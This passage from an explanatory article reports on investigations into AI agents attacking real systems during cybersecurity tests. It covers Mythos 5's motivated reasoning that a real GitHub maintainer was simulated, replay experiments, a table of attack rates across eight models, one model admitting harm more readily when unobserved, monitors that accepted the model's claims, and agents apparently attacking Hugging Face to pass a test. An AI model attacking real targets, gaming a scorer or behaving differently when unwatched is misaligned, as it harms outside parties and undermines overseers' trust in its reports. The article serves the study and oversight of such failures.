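Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such files, so finding one is little evidence that the maintainer is simulated. Another argument was circular: the exercise must be solvable, so this route must be the intended one, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

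Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used more than any other model, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. Every invalid argument also favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes favour the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They knew the maintainer was real, which weakens the comparison because people spot bad arguments more easily when the conclusion is false.

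Anthropic had already changed its mind about a similar case. In July it reported that Claude models had attacked real systems during its own tests, apparently because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed. For Mythos 5, three experiments were particularly relevant:

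- Making it clearer that the environment was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Separate copies of the model saw the same pieces of evidence without the history of the task, and were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to complete.
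- The model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

Anthropic also did its own analysis of AISI's incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

### What could each method establish?

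Reading the records suited the Hugging Face case because nobody knew in advance what to look for. An experimenter would probably not have thought to vary whether agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts. Investigators got that idea from the agents' messages. The records also covered several days of interactions among hundreds of agents, which would be difficult to recreate.

A more direct test of the conclusion would have been to replay an agent from just before it joined the attack and tell it that the scorer checked only the flag. If the agent wanted a passing score, it would probably have submitted the flag and stopped. The investigators couldn't run this test on the internal OpenAI model that made up about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that even its own researchers had no access.

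Replaying an incident also helps overseers avoid reading too much into a single run. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic ran it again from earlier points, it usually continued attacking, so an overseer who read only the original transcript might have wrongly concluded that it would not knowingly harm a real company. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed.

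Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether Mythos 5's behaviour was unusual. OpenAI made the GPT models, and Anthropic made the rest.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave in runs where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
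| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but their stated reasons suggest that GPT-5.5 would be more likely to attack if attacking were easier. Some of the other figures are hard to interpret because the challenge was simulated. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models recognised much more often than Mythos 5 that the challenge was a test of alignment, so their lower rates may not mean they are better aligned.

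Replays test only the changes that researchers think of, and ruling out one explanation can leave several others. AISI's experiments are good evidence that Mythos 5 would have attacked even with clear information that the maintainer was real. They don't show whether it was pursuing the flag, a high score or something else that its training had rewarded. Järviniemi and colleagues think the most likely motive was completing the task, but say this is difficult to analyse. Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, even with access to the training data.

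### Do motives distract from the companies' decisions?

In each incident, people had chosen the task, switched off some safeguards and failed to stop the agents in time. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, while Anthropic's tests had it by mistake. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. RTTNews' *AI Safety Debate Intensifies After OpenAI Model Breached Hugging Face Systems* (2026) reports a related criticism that OpenAI focuses on containing more capable models when it should slow development until alignment improves. On this view, phrases such as "motivated reasoning" make a company's failure sound like the model's fault.

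The scope of the Hugging Face investigation gives this objection some support. OpenAI and the investigators agreed not to cover OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes or how the behaviour had arisen in training. Wijk and colleagues also say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

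The test conditions can't explain why one model attacked in 83% of replays and others in 13% or fewer. The models themselves differed in some way, and the companies' training decisions are the obvious place to look for the cause. Motives also affect which remedies will work. Isolating the agents properly would have protected Hugging Face, but agents strongly motivated to pass an impossible test would still have had a reason to cheat. To remove that reason, OpenAI would have to change the tasks it sets or the behaviour it rewards. Monitoring depends on motives too. Anthropic found that new monitors designed to read a model's reasoning would have missed Mythos 5's attack in Anthropic's own tests, because they too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.
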